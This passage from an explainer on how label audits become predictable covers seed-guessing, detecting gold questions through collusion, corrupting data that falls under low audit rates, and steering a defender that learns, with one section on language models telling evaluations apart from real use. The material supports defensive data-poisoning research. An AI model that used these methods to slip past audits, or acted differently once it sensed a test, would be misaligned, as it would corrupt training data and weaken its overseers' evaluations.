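The usual scheduling software did worse because it is designed to use few schedules to save computing time. In 100-flight games modelled on US air marshals, it used 53 schedules on average. The maximum-entropy method used 99,997 different schedules in 100,000 draws.

Maximum-entropy sampling is harder when not every list is possible. Xu and colleagues prove that the patrol version is #P-hard in general, meaning it is at least as hard as some counting problems with no known fast method. It can be solved efficiently when there are only a few patrollers, or when each air marshal flies a simple round trip. For other cases, they propose a heuristic that builds a new random mixture of lists for every draw. A developer can use the exact algorithm if its reviewers can check any label, but might need such a heuristic if each reviewer can check only certain languages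 or subjects.

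## What makes an audit that is meant to be random predictable?

The sampling methods compared so far protect the defender only if each list is a random draw from the chosen policy. In practice, a person may pick the items by intuition, or a program may pick them by signs of risk that annotators can also see. Even a good computerised draw gives no protection if someone else can reproduce its random numbers.

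### People alternate too much

Psychologists have long asked people to produce random sequences, usually of the digits 1 to 9. Wagenaar (1972), in *Generation of Random Sequences by Human Subjects*, complained that experimenters had used such different conditions and definitions of randomness that few of their results could be compared. More recent studies measure how often a program can guess the next digit, which blind guessing gets right 11% of the time.

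Schulz, Schmalbach and colleagues (2012), in *Analysing Humanly Generated Random Number Sequences*, had 20 students each produce two series of 300 digits, at one digit per second. A program analysed one series, then used the last seven digits of the other to predict the next. It was correct 27% of the time on average, and 46% of the time for the most predictable student. Many of the patterns were specific to individual students, and when given two series by one student and one by another, the program could pick out the odd one up to 88% of the time.

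*An improved modeling approach to investigate biases in human random number generation* (Angelike and Musch, 2025) analysed 200 digits from each of 830 people. A model based only on the previous digit predicted 14% of digits correctly. Changing the model to account for how far apart people's choices were on the keypad, and for their tendency to pick the digits that had gone unused for longest, raised this to 26%. People also avoid repeating the digit they have just used.

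The tendency to avoid repeats matters most for audits, because an attacker wants to know who is safe more than who is next. If a supervisor picks one of nine annotators by feel each day, the person picked yesterday is probably close to safe today, even if everyone's long-run audit rate is exactly one in nine. A supervisor has far more time to choose than the participants in these experiments, who had only a second or so per digit, but the extra time could make the problem worse if the supervisor uses it to look up who was checked recently and tries to be fair.

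People are predictable even when they choose between only two options. According to the forum post *Inaccessible finely tuned RNG in humans*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote a simple program that predicts which of two keys a person will press next about 70% of the time.

People seem to randomise better when they face an opponent. *Subjective randomization in one‐and two‐person games* (Budescu and Rapoport, 1994) followed up the pair's 1992 study, in which people playing a competitive guessing game produced more random sequences than people trying to imitate coin tosses. Some patterns remained even in the game.

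### Evidence from tennis

Professional tennis is a test with expert players and high stakes. The server aims left or right, and the receiver, like a defender with one audit, must guess which side to cover. If the receiver covers each side in the right proportion, the server wins equally often in both directions. *Minimax Play at Wimbledon* (Walker and Wooders, 2001) examined 40 series of first serves from ten major matches and found a significant difference between the two win rates in only one; chance alone would produce about two. The same test rejected equal win rates for 10 of the 50 players in a laboratory card game, where chance would produce two or three. But even the tennis players changed the direction of their serves too often to be random.

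Gauriot, Page and Wooders (2023), in *Expertise, gender, and equilibrium play*, repeated the analysis with nearly 500,000 serves. Win rates again matched the theory closely for men, and for women when the receiver was highly ranked. Both men and women still switched sides too often. After serving to the right, a man who splits his serves evenly serves right again only 42% of the time, and a woman 34%. If a defender who audits one of two daily batches switched as often as the women, an attacker who always corrupted the batch in the same position as the one audited the day before would face a 34% chance of being audited instead of 50%. Higher-ranked men switched less predictably, so selection or practice may reduce the habit.

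Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024), in *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, dispute part of this. They included serves aimed at the receiver's body and modelled whole service games, and found unequal win rates for most elite servers. They estimate that better choices of direction would raise Rafael Nadal's chance of winning a service game against Novak Djokovic from 71% to 91.5%, if Djokovic didn't adapt. They also argue that frequent switching may not be a mistake, because the previous serve can affect how well the next one works. That argument doesn't apply to most auditors, because a corrupted label is worth as much to an attacker the day after an audit as on any other day, so the attacker gains by striking when a second audit is unlikely.

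### Human schedules

*Software Randomizes Airport Patrols* (2008), an article from ASIS, an association of security professionals, about the software used at Los Angeles airport, reported that people who try to vary patrols at random invariably fall into patterns.

Records show one such pattern in US Coast Guard patrols at the port of Boston, which used to peak on one day of the week and drop on another. The drop disappeared after the Coast Guard adopted scheduling software, which An and Tambe date to April 2011. The Coast Guard also redrew its patrol areas, so the software may not be the only cause. Someone who noticed the weekly pattern would know how patrol rates varied by day, including which day was quietest, but not where that day's patrols would go.

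Human habits can still affect a schedule generated by software if people can change it. *Deployed ARMOR Protection* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2008) explains that the airport police can override the program's schedules when local conditions require it. The program warns them if they repeatedly choose an option that should be rare or forbid one that should be common. A reviewer who can swap a tedious audit item for a more interesting one could distort the audit in the same way.

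### Audits that follow risk

Many defenders deliberately make audit rates unequal, because rechecking where errors are likely finds more of them. They might favour new annotators, people with past errors, disputed labels or, as Kim and colleagues suggest, influential data points. These policies make the selection rule easier to guess, because the attacker can also work out which features suggest risk. An annotator who considers what they would check in the defender's place starts with a few candidate rules and needs observations only to choose between them.

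The annotator can see some of these features, such as tenure or time spent on an item, and can estimate others that depend on information only the defender has. Suppose the defender uses its own model to sort 1,000 comparisons into an easy half, rechecked at 2%, and a difficult half, rechecked at 18%. An annotator can run the same comparisons through a freely available model and put all 30 corrupted labels among those that model rates as easy.

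| How often the annotator's model sorts an item correctly | Average audit rate of the chosen labels | Chance that all 30 pass |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (no better than guessing) | 10% | 4% |
| 80% | 5.2% | 20% |
| 90% | 3.6% | 33% |
| 100% | 2% | 55% |

These figures are based on the assumptions that the two halves are equally valuable to the attacker and that the annotator's model makes its mistakes independently. Under these assumptions, an attacker can gain a lot from an imperfect copy of the rule without having seen an audit.

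If the selection rule leaves nothing to chance, anyone who knows the rule can work out which labels will be checked. A defender who gives every label a risk score and always rechecks the 100 highest-scoring labels is running a fixed audit, however complicated the score is. Anyone who can approximate the scores can predict most of the list and is unsure only about the labels near the cut-off.

The defender can try to plan for attackers who anticipate the rule. An and Tambe describe a patrol schedule for the Los Angeles metro that gave high coverage to two stations with a lot of crime and to the stations next to them. The schedule came from a model in which criminals expect patrols at the worst stations and move one stop along. The trial lasted only two days, too short to tell whether criminals do this.

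### Steering a defender who learns

If a defender updates the rule from past findings, the attacker can also influence those findings. *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) studies a defender who doesn't know what the attacker values. The defender tries different policies, watches where the attacker strikes, and works out the best policy from the responses. The attacker responds as someone with different preferences would.

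In their example, one guard protects two targets, A and B. The attacker gains 3 from striking A when it is unguarded, 1 from striking B when it is unguarded, and nothing from striking a guarded target. The defender loses 1 from any successful strike.

1. If the attacker responds honestly, the defender learns to guard A three-quarters of the time and B one-quarter. Both targets are then worth 0.75 to the attacker. By the usual convention the attacker picks the one the defender prefers, which is A, and the defender loses 0.25 on average.
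2. If the attacker pretends that A is worth only 1, the defender learns to guard each target half the time. The attacker strikes A and gains 1.5 on average, while the defender's loss doubles to 0.5.

The even split is the defender's maximin policy, which the defender could have calculated without learning anything. Gan and colleagues prove that in games of this kind, an attacker who keeps up the pretence can always do best by steering the defender to a maximin policy. The defender then gains nothing from learning but keeps the maximin guarantee.

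How much a defender loses by ignoring manipulation depends on which attackers it considers possible. The loss was small in simulations with randomly generated attackers, but large when the attacker could pose as someone whose gains exactly matched the defender's losses. An attacker could credibly pose this way in labelling, because a developer who worries about sabotage already takes such attackers seriously.

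The guarantee also holds only if the attacker keeps up the pretence. Gan and colleagues leave a sudden change of behaviour out of their model because it would alert the defender. But an annotator who needs only one successful attack may not care about being noticed afterwards. In the same example, if the attacker pretends that A is worth only 1/9, the defender guards A 10% of the time. If the attacker then strikes A, the attacker's expected gain is 2.7 and the defender's expected loss is 0.9, which is much worse for the defender than what the maximin policy guarantees.

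Planted errors could do the same to label audits. Suppose 500 labels concern medicine and 500 concern law, and honest work fails 1% of rechecks on both topics. The defender starts by rechecking 10% of each, then sets next month's audit rates in proportion to the failure rates. If a group of annotators submits wrong answers for an extra 8% of the law labels, the law failure rate rises to about 9%. Next month's audit rates will be about 2% for medicine and 18% for law, and 30 corrupted medical labels will again have a 55% chance of all passing.

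The attackers don't need to discover the audit rates because they have set them, although they need a rough idea of how the defender updates the rule. The 40 planted errors would lead to about four catches, and the failure rate in a small sample of audits might not be close to 9%. The attackers lose little if the defender only corrects errors, but could lose up to four accounts if one failed recheck leads to a ban. They would lose less by manufacturing a good record. If the defender audits people less after months of clean work, an annotator can lower their own audit rate by working honestly until the attack.

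### Random numbers that someone can reproduce

Most computer programs produce random-looking numbers with a formula that starts from a number called the seed. The same seed always gives the same sequence. Anyone who knows the seed, the program and the order of the items can therefore calculate the whole audit list before the defender uses it, even though the audit rates stay exactly as planned.

In a US lottery fraud, an insider made draws predictable by controlling the random seed. Eddie Tipton, who became head of information security at the Multi-State Lottery Association, wrote software that several state lotteries used to draw winning numbers. On a few dates each year, his hidden code replaced the normal seed with one based on values he could work out in advance. This reduced millions of possible results to a few hundred, few enough for Tipton and his associates to buy tickets for them.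 They won or tried to claim prizes from draws in five states between 2005 and 2011, and Tipton pleaded guilty in 2017. Statistical tests of the winning numbers would probably not have exposed the fraud, because the numbers looked random and the code was inactive on most days.

A defender can create a similar weakness by accident. Suppose a program draws 100 of 1,000 labels and takes its seed from the time of day in whole seconds. It can then produce at most 86,400 different lists, compared with about 10^139 for a truly random draw. An annotator who has seen which five of their 50 labels were audited can run the program with every possible seed and keep the seeds that give the same result for those 50 labels. The chance that at least one wrong seed also matches is below 1%. With the right seed, the annotator can reproduce the full list for that day, and also every later list if the program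 keeps drawing from the same sequence.

If the program takes a new seed each morning, the annotator has to guess when it will start. Knowing the exact second reveals the list, while knowing only the minute leaves 60 possible lists. Each list leaves out 90% of the labels, so about 0.9^33, or 3%, of the 1,000 labels appear on none of any given 33 lists. That is about 31 labels, enough to include all 30 corrupted ones, which pass whenever the real list is one of those 33. An annotator who knows only the minute can therefore succeed at least 33/60, or 55%, of the time.

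Programmers also often fix the seed at a number such as 42 so that others can reproduce their results. If the defender does this and restarts the program for every batch of 1,000 labels, it selects the same 100 positions for audit each time. An annotator who sees the audits in one batch knows which of their positions will go unaudited in the next.

Shuffling the labels or using maximum-entropy sampling doesn't solve the problem if those methods take their random numbers from the same seed. A seed with 86,400 possible values contains about 16 bits of randomness, and no later calculation can add more.

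## Can annotators and AI models tell which items are checks?

Keeping the random numbers secret protects an audit only if nothing about the selected items reveals that they were selected. A recheck is safe because the annotator has already submitted the work. But many defenders rely on a cheaper check, the gold question, an item with a known answer that they mix into an annotator's tasks. Annotators see gold questions before answering, so those who recognise them learn part of the random draw in time to act on it.

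Suppose 100 of the 1,000 comparisons an annotator receives are gold questions, and the annotator wants to corrupt 30 labels, none of them on gold questions.

| Share of gold questions the annotator recognises | Chance that all 30 corrupted labels avoid the others |
|---|---|
| 0% | 4% |
| 50% | 19% |
| 90% | 71% |
| 99% | 97% |

Mistaking some ordinary comparisons for gold questions barely hurts this annotator, who has hundreds of others to corrupt.

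### Why gold questions stand out

Gold questions are expensive because experts usually supply the answers. Requesters, the people who post the work, therefore keep the set small and show the same questions to many workers. An ordinary question goes to only a few workers.

*All That Glitters is Gold* (Checco, Bates and Demartini, 2018) shows that workers can exploit this difference by sharing which questions they have seen. Together they can count how often each question has appeared, and the most frequent ones are probably gold. A lone worker can't do this, because platforms avoid showing anyone the same gold question twice. The method works even if gold questions look exactly like the rest.

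*Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control* (2020) extended the study using records from two real jobs in which workers classified sentences from political texts. The last row of the table follows from the total number of answers in each job.

| | Smaller job | Larger job |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | 336 | 230 |
| Different questions | 2,700 | 13,371 |
| Share that were gold | 12.4% | 4.3% |
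| Times each ordinary question appeared | 10 | 5 |
| Times each gold question appeared, on average | about 18 | about 21 |

Checco and colleagues estimated how many observations the attack needs by modelling a job with 2,000 ordinary questions and 100 gold ones. Each worker starts with a quiz of ten gold questions, then gets pages of ten questions, one of them gold. Three workers answer each ordinary question, so a question counts as recognised gold once it has appeared more than three times. Checco and colleagues put the chance of recognising a gold question above 99.9% after 50 workers, even if each does only one page. Their stated rule seems to give about 81% at that point, and 99.9% only after about 115 workers. That is still early in the job, which would need about 670 workers at one page each.

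Gold questions are much harder to recognise when the gold set is large and each worker stays longer. If more than 16% of the questions are gold and workers do three pages each, the chance of recognition is below 20% a quarter of the way through the job.

### What colluders could get away with

Checco and colleagues didn't want to disrupt a live job, so they replayed the records with simulated cheating workers. Once the tool had enough data to flag likely gold questions, each simulated worker answered the flagged questions as the real worker had. It spent no time on unflagged questions and guessed at any gold question the tool had missed. The researchers measured the simulated workers' scores on gold questions rather than the share of gold questions the tool found.

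Average scores stayed above the 70% pass mark in every version of the test. Workers saved the most time when the researchers cut the smaller job's gold share to 4.4% or the number of answers per ordinary question to four. In those versions, after an initial period, workers needed only a fifth of the original time because they answered about two questions per page and ignored eight. In the larger job, the cheats' scores fell by about 4% and they saved about half their time.

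All the workers colluded in these simulations. Checco and colleagues didn't simulate smaller groups, but they reason that a colluding tenth of the workers would know at most as much by the end of the job as a full group would know a tenth of the way through. In the smaller job, that tenth would see each gold question about 1.8 times on average and each ordinary question once. The counts for the two kinds of question overlap too much to be useful, and Checco and colleagues expect the time saved to be negligible.

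Preference labelling could be more exposed. If each comparison normally goes to only one annotator, two colluders who find that they both received the same comparison can conclude that it is gold. If each annotator gets 100 gold questions drawn at random from a set of 400, two colluders would each recognise about 25 of their 100, and ten colluders would each recognise about 92. A single match is enough to identify a gold question, whereas estimating an audit rate from pooled observations takes hundreds of labels. A match is less conclusive if the defender also sends some ordinary comparisons to several annotators, for example to measure how often they agree.

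### What workers did when they could see the checks

The simulated workers ignored everything the tool didn't flag. To find out what people would do, Checco and colleagues recruited 244 workers from 46 countries to read customer reviews of shoes and clothes and decide whether each mentioned a problem with size or fit. Each page had five questions, one of them gold. One group had no tool, another had a tool that flagged every gold question, and the last had a tool that missed a third of them and flagged another third with low confidence.

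Workers with the reliable tool spent more time on the flagged questions, especially after the first three pages, once they had seen that the tool worked. They didn't neglect the ordinary questions, on which accuracy after the first three pages was 92.3% with the tool and 63.6% without it. Average accuracy per page was 87.3% with the tool and 79.4% without it, while total time per page didn't differ significantly. Checco and colleagues suggest that knowing where the checks were may have reduced stress. Workers with the unreliable tool behaved like those with no tool.

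The gain on ordinary questions may come more from an unusually weak comparison group than from the tool, since workers in a pilot run had answered 89.7% of the ordinary questions correctly. The participants also knew that the requester had supplied the tool, which gave them a reason to behave well. Even if the result holds for people who want to be paid and keep a good rating, we can infer little from it about an annotator who wants to damage a model, because that annotator would use the same flags to decide which questions to answer honestly.

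### Countermeasures

In *Quality Control Attack Schemes in Crowdsourcing*, a 2019 summary of this work, Checco and colleagues conclude that the most common countermeasures are ineffective in practice, though their evidence is stronger for some countermeasures than for others.

A larger gold set slows the attack, but Checco and colleagues estimate that raising the gold share from 4.4% to 12.4% would add 54% to the cost of the job. Collecting more answers to each ordinary question also narrows the gap in counts, but the requester has to pay for every extra answer, and in their tests it did little to lower the cheats' scores.

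They also simulated a requester who always shows the gold question that workers have seen least. This changed the cheats' scores by less than 2.5%, which was not statistically significant. Spreading the appearances more evenly doesn't help much because it leaves the average number of appearances per gold question unchanged.

The other countermeasures rest on argument rather than tests:

- Keeping the same workers for longer means fewer entry quizzes, so gold questions repeat less often.
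- Generating new gold questions for every worker would remove the repetition. The new versions have to differ substantially, because the tool groups questions that are nearly identical, such as sums with different numbers.
- Disguising each page's underlying code would prevent the tool from matching questions, but the platform would need major changes.
- Comparing a worker's answers on gold and ordinary questions could expose random guessing. Colluders could respond by agreeing on a common answer, such as always choosing the first option.
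- Looking for people who rush through ordinary questions would also penalise honest workers who are fast, and cheats could slow down by doing several jobs at once.

### Attention checks that a program can answer

An attention check tests whether someone is reading, and anyone who reads it can answer it. Some are short instructions, such as "please click on the answer Agree". Others hide the instruction in a long paragraph that ends with an unrelated question. A program that can answer these checks doesn't need to recognise them, because it can process every question.

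Pei, Mayer and colleagues (2020) built such a program, AC-EasyPass, in *Attention Please*. They collected 115 attention checks, mostly from surveys on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for piecework. They trained the program to match questions with answers, using a general dataset that contained no attention checks. It then answered 76% of the 115 checks correctly, compared with 20% for random choice.

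Pei and colleagues tried two defences. Adding a distracting phrase that mentioned a wrong option lowered the program's accuracy to 55%, but retraining on similar examples raised it to 61%. Adding typos lowered accuracy to 30%, but an ordinary spelling checker fully corrected about 60% of the altered questions. Typos can also annoy honest participants.

Language models have since made a specialised program unnecessary. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, found that three commercial chatbots all passed the reading-comprehension check in their survey on drones and privacy. They gave the survey to 250 people in July and August 2025 and looked for signs of chatbot use, mainly repeated copy-pasting and admissions by participants. They found these signs in 8% of responses to the basic version on Prolific, a platform aimed at researchers, and in 84% on Mechanical Turk.

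Yet only 67% of the suspected chatbot users passed the comprehension check, compared with 91% of the others. Xu and Malkin think some people used a chatbot for the written answers and clicked through the multiple-choice questions themselves. So the check still caught careless people, but it would not have caught someone who gave the chatbot every question.

Answers to open questions also suggested chatbot use. When asked whom they would like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 suspected users named a scientist or technologist, compared with one of the other 153 participants. When asked the shape of a red ball, 80% of suspected users described it as a sphere or spherical, while most others said "round" or "circle". These differences depend on how current chatbots answer, and a user could hide them by asking the chatbot for short, casual answers. Xu and Malkin also could not be certain who had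 used a chatbot.

Preventing chatbot use is difficult too. When Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, they still suspected at least 27.5% of participants of using a chatbot, and 29% gave poor answers, such as "yes" to an open question. On Prolific, they detected no chatbot use after simply asking people to avoid it. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) surveyed researchers who collect data from crowd workers, and 61% reported using attention checks against chatbots. Of the 100 who had collected free text, 44 had noticed answers written by a language model.

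### Checks on preference labels

Developers still depend on crowd workers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes hiring them for preference selection and safety evaluation, among other tasks. Gold questions are harder to write for preferences than for facts because, as *Users as Annotators* (2025) points out, many comparisons have no correct answer.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a large preference dataset that combined several checks. Attention tests made up 9.4% of the tasks in the training phase. In the main phase, annotators had to justify 28% of their choices in writing. The project removed more than 350 people who failed several checks. Attention tests during training can remove careless people early, but an attacker can behave well until training ends and then start corrupting labels. Written justifications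 are still required in the main phase, but a chatbot can write them.

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, studied which checks reveal most about an annotator. In their model, a company checks *n* answers and pays a bonus if the annotator passes. They prove that the company's loss from not observing effort directly shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(*n* log *n*). Checking 100 answers instead of 25 would therefore cut the loss by a factor of about 2.4.

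They recommend gold questions that have clear answers and resemble ordinary questions. They find these questions by using a reward model to pick the comparisons in which one answer is most clearly better. On most of the six datasets they tested, the reward model agreed with human annotators on more than 90% of the tenth of comparisons it was most certain about. In an experiment with 90 people on Prolific, failing a realistic gold question predicted poor quality in an annotator's other work better than failing an obvious instruction such as "Please select the first option".

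An attacker could exploit Liu and colleagues' method because it takes its gold questions from the most clear-cut comparisons, which are a recognisable group. An annotator with a similar reward model could answer the clearest 10% honestly and corrupt labels only in the rest. As with risk-based auditing, the annotator can work out the selection rule without seeing any checks. Liu and colleagues suggest that experts could filter the candidates further, but every gold question would still come from the same group. If the defender also used some harder comparisons, an attacker would be less certain of avoiding the checks, although failures on those comparisons would be weaker evidence of dishonesty.

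### How often models recognise tests

Language models can also recognise checks, in this case evaluations of the models themselves. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models a mixture of 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real use and asked which were which. They scored each model by AUROC, the chance that it rates a random evaluation as more test-like than a random real conversation. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

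The scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model tested in each of the three commercial families scored highest in its family; Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.87 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.83. Four open-weight models scored between 0.78 and 0.81. Li and colleagues also cite a study by Needham and colleagues (2025), in which the best scores were 0.83 overall and 0.95 on tasks where the model acts as an agent.

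Models also label many real conversations as tests. In a separate comparison, six models labelled real coding sessions as "evaluation" about half the time. AUROC is less affected by this because it depends only on how the model ranks the transcripts. However, the ranking can still depend on which model wrote the transcript. Every judge rated transcripts written by Claude models as more like real use, and the writing model's identity accounted for 11% of the variation in scores.

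These figures come from asking a model directly, which Li and colleagues treat as an upper limit on what it would notice unprompted. Other researchers count how often a model mentions being tested in its written reasoning, and Li and colleagues collect some earlier figures of this kind. Others look in the model's internal activity for signs that it is thinking about being tested. *Evaluation Awareness*, which summarises Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, gives figures for this method, as does the website Live in the Future, which reports on an Anthropic paper of May 2026.

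| What researchers measured | Rate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioning a test during alignment evaluations | up to a third of runs | Li and colleagues |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioning a test | rose from 20% to 80% during training | Li and colleagues |
| Internal signs in Claude Mythos Preview, main behavioural tests | about 29% of transcripts | *Evaluation Awareness* |
| Unspoken signs in Claude, coding benchmark | 26% of problems | Live in the Future |
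| Unspoken signs in Claude, tests involving destructive code | 16% | Live in the Future |
| Unspoken signs in Claude, real conversations | under 1% | Live in the Future |

The rates aren't directly comparable, because the models, tests and methods differ. According to Anthropic's June 2026 report on Claude Sonnet 5, the model mentions tests significantly more often than its predecessors, with only modest effects on its behaviour so far. Open-weight models can recognise tests too. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all six open-weight models it examined, from four families, distinguish internally between evaluation and real use.

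### Recognising a test is not predicting a recheck

These rates measure how well a model can tell tests from real use. The tests are purpose-written and differ from real use in ways a model can learn, such as an artificial scenario or an unusually tidy question. A random recheck gives a model no such differences to detect, because all the items are real work and the defender randomly picks which ones to recheck.

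If every item is equally likely to be audited and nothing about the random draw leaks, a model that spots tests perfectly would still score exactly 0.5 at guessing which items the defender will recheck. So would an annotator who recognises every gold question. If the defender also rechecks a random 10% of the ordinary labels, the chance that all 30 corrupted labels pass is still only 4%.

Recognising tests can help predict rechecks if the audit rate depends on features that the annotator or model can see, or if the defender marks items for audit before the work is done. Otherwise, a model that correctly identifies a conversation as real rather than a planted test still can't tell whether it will be rechecked.

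## Do inspected people exploit predictable inspections in practice?

Annotators can't tell which of their finished work will be randomly rechecked, but many real inspections aren't random. Inspectors may always come on the same weekday, or an agency may publish its inspection dates in advance. Economists have measured how people respond to such inspections in fish markets, on roads and in cities with air-quality monitors.

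People under inspection can learn when inspectors will come, which is leakage because it concerns the audit rates or the draw. They can also learn how to pass an inspection while still breaking the rules, for example by hiding the evidence. This isn't leakage, because knowing how to hide evidence doesn't help anyone predict who will be inspected next. A more random policy doesn't make the evidence harder to hide. The defence also assumes that an audit exposes any corruption present, and hiding evidence weakens that assumption.

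### Illegal fish in Chile

Chile bans the sale of Pacific hake every September, when the fish reproduces. In *Slippery Fish*, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022) report a randomised trial they ran with the national fisheries service during the 2015 ban. Fish vendors move between open-air markets in groups called circuits, which follow a fixed weekly pattern. The researchers assigned 83 circuits to inspections and left 23 without them. A vendor caught selling hake lost the fish and paid a $200 fine, about two weeks' earnings.

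The trial varied two features of the inspections independently:

- **Predictability.** In 39 circuits, inspectors kept to a regular timetable, such as Mondays and Wednesdays at 9 a.m. In the other 44, the researchers picked new days each week.
- **Frequency.** Inspectors planned one visit a week to 49 circuits and two a week to the other 34.

Inspectors' records would have missed any vendor who avoided detection, so the researchers sent 29 mystery shoppers to try to buy hake. Most were women in their forties, like the markets' typical customers. The shoppers made about 900 visits to stalls without knowing which markets had been assigned to inspections. They counted a stall as selling hake even if the vendor kept the fish out of sight or said it had been frozen before the ban.

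The table shows how much further the share of stalls selling hake fell with each type of inspection than without inspections. (Sales fell by 36 percentage points even in the comparison markets.)

| Inspections | Additional fall in stalls selling hake | Standard error | Cost per fish saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable | 6.0 points | 8.3 | $13.11 |
| Unpredictable | 19.2 points | 9.4 | $4.51 |
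| Twice a week | 7.0 points | 9.5 | $17.79 |
| Once a week | 16.2 points | 9.0 | $4.13 |

The difference between predictable and unpredictable inspections was statistically significant (p = 0.036). Unpredictable inspections cost 10% more to run, because inspectors had to be available on more days, but they saved about three times as many fish.

Inspectors in the trial never reached almost a third of the circuits assigned to them, which probably makes all the effects look smaller. They also visited the unpredictable circuits slightly more often, about 2.7 times in the month compared with 2.4 for the predictable ones, so the timetable may not explain the whole gap.

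### How quickly vendors learned the timetable

Vendors had few visits to learn from. In the predictable circuits they reached at least once, inspectors made an average of two visits per circuit under the weekly plan and five under the twice-weekly plan. But it takes far fewer observations to learn a timetable than an audit rate. If vendors in a circuit trade six days a week, three visits on randomly chosen trading days would all fall on the same weekday only one time in 36, so a vendor who sees three Tuesday visits in a row can be fairly sure that the fourth will also be on a Tuesday.

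The changes in sales fit this kind of learning. After Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak controlled for the total number of visits, hake sales in the second half of the month fell by a further 9 points for each additional market in a circuit that inspectors visited. The same number of visits therefore reduced sales more when inspectors spread them across markets than when they returned to the same one.

The evidence that vendors moved their sales to days without inspections is weaker. In the first half of the month, vendors were 25 percentage points less likely to sell hake on weekdays that inspectors never visited than on those they did. In the second half, the gap was about 6 points. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak interpret the change as a shift towards uninspected days, but call the evidence suggestive because inspectors chose which of a circuit's markets to visit. If they went where hake was most common,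 sales on inspected days could have fallen more because they started higher.

### Learning how to pass

Vendors also learned to pass inspections. Some kept their hake in a cooler behind the price board and sold it to customers who asked. Others put fresh fish on ice and claimed to have frozen it in August, because inspectors tended to be lenient about frozen hake. Many of these vendors admitted to the mystery shoppers that the fish was fresh. Stalls without a freezer were, if anything, more likely to sell "frozen" hake.

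In the inspected circuits, 7.2% of vendors sold supposedly frozen hake and 3.2% sold hidden hake. Shoppers found neither in uninspected markets more than 10 kilometres from an inspected one. Among inspected stalls that still sold hake, the share hiding or freezing it rose to nearly 70% by the end of the month. Part of that rise must be because some open sellers stopped selling hake, which made evasive sellers a larger share of those who remained. Inspectors found illegal hake at 11% of the stalls they checked, about a third of the rate shoppers found.

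Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak model the vendor's choice. Selling hake is worth *v*, the fine is *F*, and the vendor believes that an inspector will come with probability *p*. Hiding the fish costs *c* and gives the vendor a chance *g* of escaping the fine if an inspector does come. The expected payoffs are:

- selling openly: *v* − *Fp*
- selling from hiding: *v* − *Fp*(1 − *g*) − *c*
- not selling: 0

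The vendor updates *p* with the Beta-Bernoulli rule, as an annotator who counts audits would. The chance of escape, *g*, rises with every visit because the vendor learns from each one where inspectors look.

In the paper's simulations, the fine is 18 times the average value of selling, hiding costs a tenth of that value, and *g* can reach 70%. An average vendor who can only sell openly should stop once *p* exceeds 1/18, or 5.6%. One who has learned to hide fish well can continue until *p* reaches 0.9/(18 × 0.3), or 16.7%, which is three times as high.

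In the model, spreading inspections evenly can also be a mistake. If inspectors can manage a combined rate of 25% across two markets, an equal split gives each market 12.5%, and experienced vendors still end up selling in both. Concentrating on one market stops sales there. With a combined rate of 40%, an equal split gives each market 20%, which stops sales in both. A defender auditing annotators who only want to save time could face the same problem, since even random audits won't deter them if the rate is too low.

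### Can more audits make things worse?

Each inspection makes the vendor expect more inspections, which discourages sales, but the vendor also learns from it how to pass the next one. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2019), in an earlier version of *Slippery Fish*, connect this to a model by Okat (2016). In that model, every audit is a chance to learn the audit method's weaknesses, so an auditor may deter more fraud by auditing less, even if audits are free.

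The Chilean results suggest this but don't establish it. Weekly inspections reduced sales by 9 points more than twice-weekly ones, but a difference at least that large would arise by chance 28% of the time if frequency had no effect. The two groups behaved similarly at first and diverged later in the month, as they would if sellers were learning. However, the researchers hadn't specified their tests of the learning model in advance, and under that model frequent visits can either raise or lower sales in the short run. In one simulation, inspecting 50% of the time worked better than inspecting 30% of the time except between periods 12 and 24.

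The evidence that inspections taught vendors to evade them is stronger, because the shoppers saw the evasion directly and found none in distant uninspected markets. A defender who audits more often should therefore check whether each audit still catches as much as before.

The same can happen with label audits. If a defender raises the audit rate in the running example from 10% to 20%, annotators may learn from the extra audits which corrupted labels reviewers tend to miss, and that would lower the effective rate.

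| Share of rechecked corrupted labels that reviewers catch | Effective rate | Chance that all 30 pass |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 25% | 5% | 21% |

If reviewers caught everything before, doubling the audits helps as long as they still catch more than half. Annotators could use detailed feedback to learn what reviewers miss, for example by noticing that reviewers rarely overrule a label when the two answers are close in quality.

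### Drunk-driving checkpoints in India

Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues (2024), in *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources*, tested a different kind of predictability with the police in Rajasthan. Their 2010–2011 trial covered 223 police stations, 76 of which ran no campaign. Drivers had little experience of checkpoints. Surveyors spent 925 nights in areas without a campaign and saw checkpoints on only seven of them.

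Before the random assignment, each police chief named the three best places to catch drunk drivers. In 75 areas, police set up checkpoints only at the best of the three, on the best day of the week. In the other 72, checkpoints rotated among all three places on random days. The researchers also randomly varied the number of checkpoints, usually from one to three a week.

Rotating checkpoints reduced night-time accidents by 35% and night-time deaths by 36%, although the estimate for deaths is less certain (p just under 0.08). With fixed checkpoints, accidents fell by about 8% and deaths by about 22%, but neither drop is statistically distinguishable from zero. The difference between the two strategies is significant for accidents but not for deaths. In the paper's abstract, the reductions for rotating checkpoints are 17% and 25%, but in the results section those figures are averages over both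 strategies.

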